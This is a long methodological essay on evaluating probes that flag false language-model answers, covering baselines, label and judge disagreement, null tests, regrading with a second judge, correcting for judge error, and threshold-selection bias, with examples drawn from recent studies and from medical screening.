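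A length baseline would be useful here too. The simplest of the five probes, with an AUROC of 0.744, averages activations over 96 token positions, and the researchers filled unused positions with zeros. If those zeros count in the average, as the formula implies, shorter answers have smaller averages, and the probe can use this difference to score answers by length. The paper's baselines all measure text similarity and have AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42, which means they rank answers backwards. Reversing their scores would give an AUROC of about 0.59, still well below the probes.

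#### How much the choice of labels can matter

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained the same kind of probe on two sets of labels and tested each version against both. The probe was a small neural network reading a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One set of labels came from GPT-5 and the other from AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency. The paper cites Santilli and colleagues (2025) for AlignScore's close correlation with human judgments on short answers.

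To compute the prediction-rejection ratio, they discard answers, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and track the average correctness of the rest. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0.

| Training labels | Test labels | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | −0.08 |
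| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

On long answers, the probe trained on GPT-5's labels scores 0.69 against those labels but slightly worse than chance against AlignScore's. Reporting only the 0.69 would hide this. But changing the judge doesn't always lower the score. On short answers, the probe trained on AlignScore's labels scores higher against GPT-5's labels than against AlignScore's.

One judge's labels may be easier to predict than the other's, so it helps to test all four combinations. Subtracting the average of the two mismatched rows from the average of the two matched rows accounts for this. The advantage of matching labels is about 0.08 for short answers and 0.40 for long ones.

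The −0.08 doesn't show which labels are at fault. The long answers were responses to medical research questions, but the model sometimes replied with only yes or no. AlignScore gave these replies low scores, so its labels partly reflected the form of the answer. One member of Stacey's team also compared pairs of outputs by hand, with 50 usable pairs from each of three datasets. On short answers, both AlignScore and GPT-5 matched that person's preferences well. On news summaries, agreement was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for AlignScore, where 1 is perfect, but the intervals overlapped widely. When two judges disagree this much about a probe, researchers need human labels on a sample of the same answers.

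### What a probe has to beat

Even with good test labels, a high score doesn't show that the probe needed the activations. A detector trained on the same labels using only the output might have done equally well.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of LLM judges. The judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, graded news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers trained the probes on human experts' ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on 320 others. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For fluency, Gemma's own grades scored −0.42, while a probe on a few dozen features of its activations scored 0.56.

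This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on expert ratings and the judge was not. Gemma was instructed to look for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the set was in lower case. If Gemma marked them all down for that, all its grades would be too low. Any method trained on the experts' ratings could correct such a shift without using activations.

Haldar and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on the same ratings but gave it only the judge's output. This classifier agreed with the experts better than the raw grades did, but not as well as the probe on the activations. A classifier using surface statistics of the text reached at most 0.14 on fluency, while the weakest activation probe reached 0.42. These controls are decent evidence that the activations held information beyond the judge's output and the surface statistics. On factual consistency,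 however, the probe scored 0.56, lower than the 0.64 for Gemma's own grades.

In the running example, the researchers could train a logistic regression as a baseline on the same 2,000 marked answers, using only the length of each answer and the probability the model gave it. If a language model can grade the answers with little compute, the regression could also use the probability that the grader assigns to "false". This probability is better than the verdict alone because it shows how close the decision was. The researchers would then compare the baseline with the probe on the 1,000 evaluation answers, using judge B's labels for both.

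A baseline with no training can also be hard to beat. Stacey and colleagues used the probability the model gave its whole answer as a baseline. On short answers from Llama, this scored 0.57 against AlignScore's labels. The probe scored 0.63 when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test, but 0.46 when they came from a mixture of other datasets. Across two models and four kinds of shift in the training data, only one method in one setting beat the untrained baseline on short answers. On long answers, however, the baseline was no better than chance. Stacey and colleagues also found that 46% of the earlier papers they surveyed had no strong untrained baseline.

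### A null test for the comparison

A probe with activations can beat an output-only baseline even when the activations add no information. Suppose an output score O is −1, 0 or 1, and the chance that the answer is correct depends only on O². A logistic regression on O alone can't fit this relationship, so adding R = O² from the activations as a second input helps, although O already determines R.

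*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and tests how often such false gains occur in practice, using image classifiers rather than language models. Some earlier work had added "routing" signals, which describe how a network directs information through its layers, to probes that predict whether the classifier is right. When the probe improved, researchers often concluded that the routing signals contained information about errors that the classifier's output lacked.

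Their test creates a situation in which that conclusion must be false:

1. On half of the data, fit a simple model that predicts correctness from the classifier's confidence alone.
2. On the other half, keep the real outputs and routing signals, but replace the correctness labels with random draws from that model.
3. Train one probe on the outputs and another on the outputs plus the routing signals, and compare them as usual.

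The new labels depend only on confidence, so routing can't add any information about them. Yet the comparison showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 trials when the probes were small neural networks with confidence as the only output feature. It showed no gains with linear probes.

The apparent gain arose mostly because the baseline, an output-only probe, was undertrained. This happened because the software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison measured the quality of the probabilities, using metrics such as log loss. Two versions can make the same yes-or-no predictions, and so have the same accuracy, while one gives much worse probabilities. On average, selecting by accuracy kept the output-only probe from round 18 of training, whereas selecting by log loss would have kept the version from round 56.

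Liang and colleagues recorded complete training runs and compared selection by accuracy with selection by log loss on the same runs. Selecting by accuracy gave 50 false gains in 120 trials, and selecting by log loss gave none. In a second implementation, they replaced the routing signals with random numbers, and 80 of 120 trials still showed a "gain" under the accuracy rule.

Shuffling the extra features among the examples is a more common control, but it didn't solve the problem. Comparisons with shuffled routing still showed a gain in 308 of 1,920 trials of the neural-network probes. Shuffling breaks routing's link to the outputs as well as any link to correctness, so the shuffled features aren't a fair substitute for real but uninformative ones.

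The same three steps would work for a probe on a language model, with activations in place of routing signals. Researchers should run the whole procedure on the redrawn labels, including the choice of layer and checkpoint, because either choice can create a false gain. A comparison that passes this test can still miss a real signal. When Liang and colleagues planted a small one, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 trials, while a permutation test that reassigned routing signals among examples with similar outputs found it in 21.

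### Good overall scores and poor choices

A probe can pass all these checks and still be of little use for choosing among ten answers to the same question. As in the running example, *The Illusion of Progress* and Hoche and colleagues label only one answer per question, so their AUROCs don't measure how well a probe makes such choices. Pooling several answers per question into one AUROC would hardly help.

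Suppose a model writes ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. Nine of the ten answers are true for each of 500 easy questions, and two of the ten are true for each of 500 hard ones. One probe separates easy questions from hard ones but gives all ten answers to a question the same score. Another ranks the true answers to each question above the false ones, but its scores also vary widely from question to question for reasons unrelated to truth.

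| | Pooled AUROC | Questions answered correctly after picking one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises hard questions only | 0.85 | 55% |
| Ranks answers within a question only | 0.50 | 100% |

The probe with the pooled AUROC of 0.85 does no better than a random pick. That AUROC is based on 24.75 million pairs of one false and one true answer, and only 12,500 of those pairs (0.05%) come from the same question, so even a perfect ranking within every question would barely change it.

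The detector that Hoche and colleagues built has this limit because it gives each question a single uncertainty score, based on all 20 sampled answers. Its AUROC of 0.76 is relevant to deciding when to distrust the model, but the score can't be used to choose among the answers.

A probe that scores individual answers may still capture only a small part of the possible improvement. When Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among 1,000 answers, it achieved about 11% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought.

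Researchers who plan to use a probe for selection should compute the AUROC separately for each question that has both true and false answers, then average the results. They should also report the accuracy of the chosen answers alongside that of a random pick and a perfect one. Both measures need labels from judge B on several answers to each question, which takes more work than labelling one. Questions whose answers are all true or all false can't contribute to the within-question AUROC, so it may be based on far fewer questions than the evaluation set contains.

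## Re-scoring the gain and interpreting a disagreement

Even if a probe ranks answers well by judge B's labels, part of its measured gain may still come from judge A's mistakes. To check, researchers have B grade the same outputs that A graded and compare the two gains. B's own mistakes also change the gain it measures.

### The regrading procedure

Suppose a method picks one of ten answers to each of 1,000 new questions, and the baseline is the model's default answer. The researchers take six steps:

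1. Save one baseline output and one method output for every question, and generate nothing new after that.
2. Give each output a random code, shuffle all 2,000 together and remove anything that shows where an output came from.
3. Have judge A and judge B grade every output separately, using the same definition of a false answer.
4. Store four verdicts for each question: A's and B's on the baseline output, and A's and B's on the method's output.
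5. Compute the gain under A, the gain under B and the difference between them.
6. Draw 1,000 questions at random with replacement, keep each question's four verdicts together, and recompute all three numbers. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results for each number is its interval. This is a paired bootstrap.

The first step, re-scoring the stored outputs, is the easiest to skip. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* that re-scoring isolates the effect of the scoring, whereas re-generation also brings in the effect of new outputs. They drop a question if the judge returns no verdict, but count an empty or unreadable answer as wrong. In a paired comparison, a dropped question should be removed from both sets and from both judges' totals.

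If the baseline and the method produce the same text, one verdict should serve for both, because a judge that varies between runs could otherwise record a change where there is none. In the withholding version of the running example, every answer the method still gives is a baseline answer, so B grades the 1,000 baseline answers once and the researchers recompute the share of true ones among the 640 the method still gives. Hiding from the judge which system produced an answer has limits, because a system like the one in *Features as Rewards* leaves visible corrections in its text.

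Suppose judge A finds that false answers fell from 30% to 16%, a gain of 14 points, while judge B finds a fall from 32.5% to 25%, a gain of 7.5. The gains differ by 6.5 points. On 705 questions, the two judges record the same change between the baseline and the method. On 180, A records more improvement than B (for instance, A labels the baseline answer false and the method's answer true, while B gives both the same label), and on 115 it records less. The paired interval for the difference runs from about 3.2 to 9.8 points. Treating the four percentages as four unrelated samples would give a wider interval, 1.1 to 11.9, because it ignores how often the judges agree.

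If several outputs concern the same item, the bootstrap should resample whole items. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) did this with 300 matched cases from 112 items.

### A difference that shrank on regrading

Crayton's study compares two sets of outputs using a scorer whose mistakes may differ between the two sets, though it does not involve a probe. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. A follow-up prompt then either asked the model to reconsider or expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer counted how often the model made an unsupported claim.

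The scorer looked good overall, with an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses. By its count, the confident prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A second judge, Mistral Large 3, graded the same responses and found a 2.3-point rise, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The two results differed by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

The first of these intervals doesn't show whether the prompt had any effect, but the second is evidence that the automatic scorer overstated the effect relative to Mistral.

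The result also depended on the choice of second judge. With a more forceful prompt stating that the invented thing existed, the measured rise was 11.3 points with the automatic scorer, 7.0 with Mistral and 10.7 with a third judge, MiniMax M3. A researcher who had used only MiniMax would have largely confirmed the automatic result. Mistral's and MiniMax's verdicts differed in fewer than 5% of all cases, but that was enough to put their estimates 3.7 points apart. No person labelled the responses, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

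### Why a smaller gain under B does not prove inflation

Let p be the true share of false answers in a set of outputs. Judge B catches a share s of the false answers and clears a share c of the true ones. It therefore marks as false

reported share = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) = (s + c − 1) × p + (1 − c)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relationship for language-model judges. If s and c are the same for the baseline and the method, the last term cancels when one reported share is subtracted from the other:

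gain under B = (s + c − 1) × true gain

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result for a difference between two groups. This result is also the shrinkage from random mistakes described earlier, written in terms of what the judge gets right.

Suppose the method really cuts false answers from 30% to 20%, and B has s = 0.85 and c = 0.90.

| | True share of false answers | Share that B marks false |
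|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 0.85 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 32.5% |
| Method | 20% | 0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 25.0% |
| Gain | 10 points | 7.5 points |

B is right about 89% of the time but misses a quarter of the gain. If judge A were more accurate, with s + c − 1 = 0.9, it would measure 9 points. The two judges would then differ by 1.5 points even though A had not inflated the gain.

In the example from the procedure, A measured a gain of 14 points. If that were the true gain, B would have measured 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 points, but it measured only 7.5. Shrinkage therefore explains 3.5 points of the 6.5-point gap between the judges, and the other 3 are evidence that A overstated the gain. Correcting B's result for shrinkage gives a true gain of 7.5 / 0.75 = 10 points, so 4 of A's 14 points, or 29%, are an artefact. Taking B's result at face value would put the artefact at 6.5 points, nearly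 half of the 14.

### Correcting B's gain with human labels

Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the baseline this gives (0.325 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 30%, and for the method (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. It estimates s and c from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and treats the human labels as the truth.

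Those estimates add uncertainty. If people label 200 outputs and find 60 false and 140 true, the 95% interval for s + c − 1 runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. The corrected gain could then be from 8.8 to 11.6 points, and that range leaves out the chance variation in B's percentages. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard error grows in proportion to 1 / (s + c − 1), so a weak judge makes the correction unstable.

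With a good judge, the correction is often small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge identified 87.1% of the matching pairs and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others. The formula leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 6% to about 3.3%, because false alarms make up much of a low rate. The paper reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the results depend on the correction.

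*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a judge that caught only about 20% of the errors made by customer-transaction agents. If such a judge flags 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true error rate is 50%. If it still flags 10% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of the error-free ones, the true error rate is 33%. In the study's main batch the judge flagged nothing, so no correction was possible.

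As long as s and c stay the same, the correction still works when the share of false answers drops, as it does with any successful method. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested the correction on labelled samples whose share of correct answers differed from the test set's, and its average bias stayed below 0.007. The paper's own method, which converts judge scores into expected human scores, was off by 0.14 when the labelled sample was 30% or 70% correct.

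### When B errs differently on the two sets

A method that selects answers with a probe can easily change s and c on its outputs. If B shares some of A's mistakes, the method may select false answers that B also misses, which lowers s. If the method makes the writing more cautious or unusual, B may fail more of the method's true answers, which lowers c. The table shows how large a true gain of 10 points would appear if the researchers measured s and c only on the baseline.

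| B on the method's outputs | Share B marks false | Gain under B | "Corrected" gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.85, c = 0.90 (unchanged) | 25% | 7.5 points | 10.0 points |
| s = 0.60, c = 0.90 (misses more false answers) | 20% | 12.5 points | 16.7 points |
| s = 0.85, c = 0.85 (fails more true answers) | 29% | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |

In the second row, B's raw gain is already too high, and the correction increases the error. The labeled sample therefore needs to include outputs from both the baseline and the method, and the researchers need to estimate s and c separately for each.

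Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which the correction strengthened a wrong conclusion. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at grading Qwen's answers (s + c − 1 = 0.38) and barely better than chance on Gemma's (0.09). These were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

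| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared s and c | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate s and c | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

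estimate = human share in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's share in all outputs − judge's share in the labelled sample)

Suppose people mark 19% of a labelled sample of the method's outputs as false, while judge B marks 24% of that sample and 25% of all the method's outputs as false. With λ = 0.64, the estimate is 19% + 0.64 × (25% − 24%), or about 19.6%. The estimator chooses λ to reduce the variance. As the judge gets worse, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate moves towards the rate from the human labels. In the biology test, this estimator was the only one of the four to get the direction right, but it overstated Gemma's lead.

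Checking whether s + c − 1 is the same for both models can warn of a problem with a shared correction, but passing the check doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. On mathematics questions, Fiedler estimated s + c − 1 at 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

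Estimating a separate correction for each prompt takes many labels. Crayton tried this for the more forceful prompt, using 48 labelled responses per prompt. The correction reduced the automatic scorer's 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful alongside Mistral's direct regrade of the same responses. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates, such as 20% versus 30%, takes about 292 responses per prompt that the reference judge marks as negative. A probe evaluation would therefore need about 292 true answers from the baseline and another 292 from the method.

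If researchers can collect only a few hundred human labels, they may do better to use them on matched pairs of baseline and method outputs and report the human gain directly. The interval will be wide, but it won't depend on B's error rates.

### A new judge and new responses at the same time

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to follow complicated instructions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked each response against a list of criteria written by experts, and its score was the reward. They used no probe, so Gemini influenced the model more directly than a judge does in most probe-based methods. They tested the trained model on 81 held-out prompts, then had the original and trained models write new responses to the same prompts. GPT-5.4 mini graded the new responses.

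| | Gemini 3 Flash, original responses | GPT-5.4 mini, new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Trained model | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| p-value | 0.032 | 0.243 |
| Perfect scores, before and after | 21 and 30 | 25 and 26 |

The gain could have changed for at least three reasons, so we can't conclude that 40% of it came from Gemini's preferences.

Gemini may have inflated the gain, or GPT-5.4 mini may have shrunk it. But the two judges also scored different responses. The trained model scored 0.795 both times, so the whole change in the gain comes from the original model's score, and its second set of responses may have been better.

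The third reason is the choice of checkpoint. Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten checkpoints on the 81 prompts and reported the one Gemini scored highest. The best of ten scores probably includes some luck, which new responses from the same checkpoint would not repeat. The gain could therefore have fallen even if Gemini had graded the new responses.

The p-values exaggerate the difference between the results. Only one gain is significant, but this doesn't show that the gains differ. The reported effect sizes imply standard errors of about 0.017 for the first gain and 0.020 for the second. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.016 would have an interval from about −0.035 to 0.067. The data are compatible with no inflation and with the original gain being entirely inflation. Rao and Callison-Burch rightly call the check inconclusive.

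Regrading the original 162 responses with GPT-5.4 mini would isolate the effect of the judge. This would take about 1,200 checks, at about 7.4 criteria per response. Judging the whole training run cost about $12, so the regrading would be very cheap.

A second experiment in *Autorubric* shows a larger gap. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers using a vague one-line instruction, a version of it that a language model had revised using Gemini's feedback, or expert-curated instructions. GPT-5.4 mini again graded newly written reviews.

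| Instructions | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Revised with Gemini's feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Curated by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gain from revision fell from 0.38 to 0.16, a larger change than new reviews alone could explain. GPT-5.4 mini scored the worst reviews higher than Gemini did and the best ones lower, as a judge that makes more random mistakes would.

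The expert instructions provide a rough test of that explanation, because they were written without Gemini's feedback. If GPT-5.4 mini had compressed Gemini's scale by the same factor everywhere, the first two rows would predict about 0.73 for the expert instructions, but the actual score was 0.78. This hints that Gemini's scores were biased towards the instructions revised with its feedback, though a gap of 0.05 could be chance with only ten papers. A probe evaluation could include a similar control by scoring an improved version of the outputs that judge A didn't help produce.

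### Saved outputs and a second judge

Other studies regraded saved outputs, so any change came from the judge. Berriche and colleagues evaluated ten models on cybersecurity questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade nine models' answers, including GPT-5.4's. The judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored its own answers 0.22 points higher than Claude did, the largest difference for any model.

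The judges agreed this closely largely because of the task. Most questions were multiple-choice, and the judge was given the correct answer. When two people checked 120 cases chosen to be hard, GPT-5.4 was right on 113 of them (94.2%). Changing the judge raised some scores and lowered others. Llama 3.3 scored 0.21 points lower under GPT-5.4 than under Claude, while GPT-5.4's own score rose, so the gap between the two models changed by 0.43 points. A change of that size would hardly affect a gain of 5 points but could account for most of a gain of half a point. The audit didn't optimise any model against GPT-5.4's verdicts, so it doesn't test what happens after a method has learned a judge's mistakes.

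#### When only one measure moves

Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, used one Gemini model to write test conversations for AI agents and another to score them, then had Alibaba's Qwen3.5 score the same 391 records. The average score for correct use of software tools didn't change, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.79. Qwen's average score for coherence was 0.16 lower than Gemini's on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation was 0.42.

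A uniformly stricter judge would not change a gain, but Qwen's strictness varied. It scored coherence 0.11 lower than Gemini did for conversations about the programming tool Git, but 0.25 lower for those about the drawing program Illustrator. As a result, Illustrator scored 0.10 higher than Git under Gemini but 0.04 lower under Qwen. If Git had been the baseline and Illustrator the method, the judges would have disagreed about whether the method helped. Karumuri and colleagues had no human scores to show which judge was right, and they describe the coherence levels as dependent on the judge.

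Illustrator's score fell from 0.90 to 0.82 under Qwen, a smaller shift of the same kind that was hidden in the average for tool use. An overall average can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions, so researchers should compare the judges on each measure and each type of question.

#### Five scorers in mathematics and code

The clearest agreement comes from *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026). Fetanat trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, varying the reward scorer between runs, and then had every scorer grade the same saved answers. The mathematics scorers were two language-model judges and three programs that compared the final answer with a reference. A problem counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one of 32 answers.

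All seven trained models improved by 28 to 33 points under all five scorers, and the measured gain for any one model varied by at most 1.1 points between scorers. In one run, the training judge was the same model as the one being trained, which might encourage favouritism. The gain was 33.0 points under that judge, 32.9 under exact matching and 33.2 under a judge ten times larger. So reusing the training judge need not inflate a gain noticeably when the judge has a reliable reference answer. However, all five scorers used the same reference answers, so any errors in those answers would affect all of them.

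For code, the two language-model judges scored the untrained model at 96.0% and 95.5%, which left room for gains of at most 4.0 and 4.5 points. The measured gains were between 0.2 and 1.4 points. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed both gained 0.7 points under the larger judge, but 0.5 and 1.4 under the smaller one. Fetanat had not saved the verdicts on individual problems, so there was no way to compute paired intervals or tell whether the gains were real.

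The program that ran the code tests should have been the better judge, but an audit found four defects in it, each of which could let wrong code pass. One benchmark's tests never ran. Fetanat withdrew the affected results. A program therefore needs checking before it serves as judge B, for example by confirming that it passes known correct answers and fails known wrong ones.

Even a repaired program can disagree with a judge for reasons unrelated to quality. On one set of code problems, the larger judge's scores for untrained models were about 80 points higher than the test program's. The tests called functions by name, but the prompts hadn't told the models what names to use. When Fetanat added the names to the prompts, the share of problems on which Qwen passed the tests at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. On another benchmark, where the prompts had always included the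 names, the gap was only 5 to 9 points. When two judges disagree widely, it is worth reading some of the disputed outputs before blaming either one.

#### When only the internal score rises

The robot experiment in *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, described earlier, is an extreme case. The robot succeeded from all four starting conditions when it chose its own movements, but from only one when the method chose them by the internal score. Choosing movements at random also succeeded from only one.

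The four trials give no reason to believe that the selection helped, but they are too few to show that it did harm, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

### What each pattern supports

The table assumes that both judges graded the same saved and shuffled outputs, except where a row specifies otherwise.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Both gains are clearly above zero, and the interval for their difference is narrow and close to zero | The gain holds under both judges. Mistakes that they share could still inflate it. |
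| The judges' levels differ but their gains match | One judge is stricter. The gain stands, but finding the true error rate takes human labels. |
| B's gain is smaller by about as much as its error rates predict | There is no sign of inflation. B's corrected gain is worth reporting beside the raw one. |
| B's gain is smaller than its error rates predict, with those rates measured on both sets | A overstated the gain. B's corrected gain is the better estimate. |
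| B finds no gain, with a narrow interval, and human labels agree | The method raised A's scores without improving the outputs. |
| B's gain is larger than A's | A may make more random mistakes, or B may miss more of the method's false answers. Human labels on both sets can separate the two. |
| The interval for the difference includes both zero and large values | The check is inconclusive, even if only one of the gains is significant. |
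| B graded newly generated outputs | The result tests the gain as a whole. It can't isolate A's effect. |
| A judge gives the baseline a nearly perfect score | That judge has too little room to measure a gain. Harder questions or a stricter judge would help. |
| The probe's score rises but B's score doesn't | The method satisfies the probe. There is no evidence that the outputs improved. |

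## Thresholds chosen with the evaluation set's labels

If the researchers tried many thresholds on the evaluation set and reported the best, some of the reported accuracy is luck. This inflation can remain even if Judge B regrades every output. Running the same threshold search on a probe with random scores shows how much luck to expect.

### The best cutoff for a useless probe

Suppose such a probe scores ten answers, five false (the positives) and five true. Any threshold fixed in advance gives 50% accuracy on average. The researchers instead sort the answers from highest score to lowest, try every cutoff and keep the one that gives the most correct verdicts.

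They start with a cutoff above every score. The probe then flags nothing and is right about the five true answers. As they lower the cutoff, each false answer it passes adds one correct verdict and each true answer removes one. The running total is a walk that starts at 0, steps up for a false answer and down for a true one, and returns to 0 after all ten. If H is the highest point of the walk and there are n answers of each kind,

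best accuracy = 1/2 + H / (2n)

For example, if the order is false, true, false, false, true, true, false, true, true, false, the walk peaks at 2 after the fourth answer. A cutoff there gives an accuracy of 50% + 2/10 = 70%.

The next step is to count the orders in which the walk reaches some height k. Take any such walk and, from the moment it first reaches k, turn every later up-step into a down-step and the reverse. The original walk ended at 0, which is k below that point, so the reflected one ends k above it, at 2k. Every walk that ends at 2k must pass through k, so each comes from exactly one original. A walk of 2n steps that ends at 2k has n + k up-steps, which gives

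P(H ≥ k) = C(2n, n + k) / C(2n, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average of H is the sum of these probabilities for k from 1 to n. With n = 5 that is (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 252 = 1.53, so the best cutoff is right 50% + 1.53/10 = 65.3% of the time on average. The sum also has a short form:

average H = ½ × (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1)

With 50 answers of each kind, the average H is 5.78 and the best cutoff is right 55.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for 500 of each. With n answers of each kind, the excess over 50% shrinks roughly as 0.44/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. If the researchers also use the evaluation set to choose whether high or low scores mean "false", the average accuracy with five answers of each kind rises to 73.2%.

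Statisticians use this formula in a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (2011) credits the formula to B. V. Gnedenko and V. S. Korolyuk, who published it in 1952, and traces the reflection argument to Désiré André. When the samples differ in size, the up-steps and down-steps also differ in size, and *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) replaces the formula with a step-by-step count.

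When the classes are unequal, it is easier to use recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for a useless probe at any fixed threshold. In the running example, with 400 false answers and 600 true ones, the best cutoff for a useless probe would give a difference of about 0.04 on average. With only 20 false answers among the 1,000, the average difference would be about 0.13. The bias depends mostly on the number of examples in the rarer class, so a large evaluation set with few positives offers little protection.

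### Data-driven cutoffs in medicine

Doctors make the same choice when they turn a blood level or a questionnaire score into a diagnosis. They usually use the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, so the index equals recall minus the false-positive rate, as above.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, simulated a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84% at the best cutoff. When they picked the cutoff from the same patients they used to measure accuracy, both figures came out at about 90% in studies of 40 patients and about 86% in studies of 200. They also tried to remove the bias by smoothing the ROC curve or assuming a particular distribution of scores. These methods helped, but they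 did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with real patients. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cutoff in that population was a score of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and measured sensitivity in two ways.

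| Participants per sample | Bias in sensitivity, cutoff chosen in the sample | Bias in sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Specificity stayed within a percentage point of its true value throughout. Only about one participant in ten had major depression, so a sample of 100 included about ten cases, and chance could affect sensitivity more than specificity.

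The chosen cutoffs varied even more than the accuracy. In samples of 100, they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples gave a cutoff of 8. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which 76% found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended the new cutoff for their own population. Levis and colleagues drew all their samples from a single population, so chance alone can produce such differences. If a probe paper reports a different best threshold for every model or dataset, those differences may also be due to chance.

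These results are fairly reassuring for the running example. Searching for a threshold on 1,000 answers, 400 of them false, would probably add only a point or two. The larger danger is that the threshold fails on new data.

### Pikachu's threshold, fixed in advance

Graph-based network intrusion detectors look for attackers moving between computers. They treat each computer as a point and each connection as an edge, and score every edge for how unusual it is. One such detector, Pikachu, scores the edges recorded after its training period and then sets its threshold using the labels of those same edges. Nobody could use this kind of threshold, called transductive, in a live network, because it has to be set before the attack happens.

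In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) tested thresholds chosen without the evaluation set's labels. They split the later edges into two halves by time, chose the threshold on the first half and applied it unchanged to the second. On LANL, a record of logins that includes attacks by a team of human testers, the share of attack campaigns with at least one flagged edge fell from 59.6% to 0%. On CI-2017, a set of scripted attacks in a laboratory network, F1 fell by 75.3 percentage points.

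| Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL | −66.4 | +17.1 | −9.3 | −16.3 | −71.1 |
| CI-2017 | −83.6 | −16.2 | −68.5 | −75.3 | −6.2 |
| Campus | −0.1 | +0.7 | −54.5 | −62.3 | +0.3 |
| OpTC | 0.0 | +34.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −13.5 |

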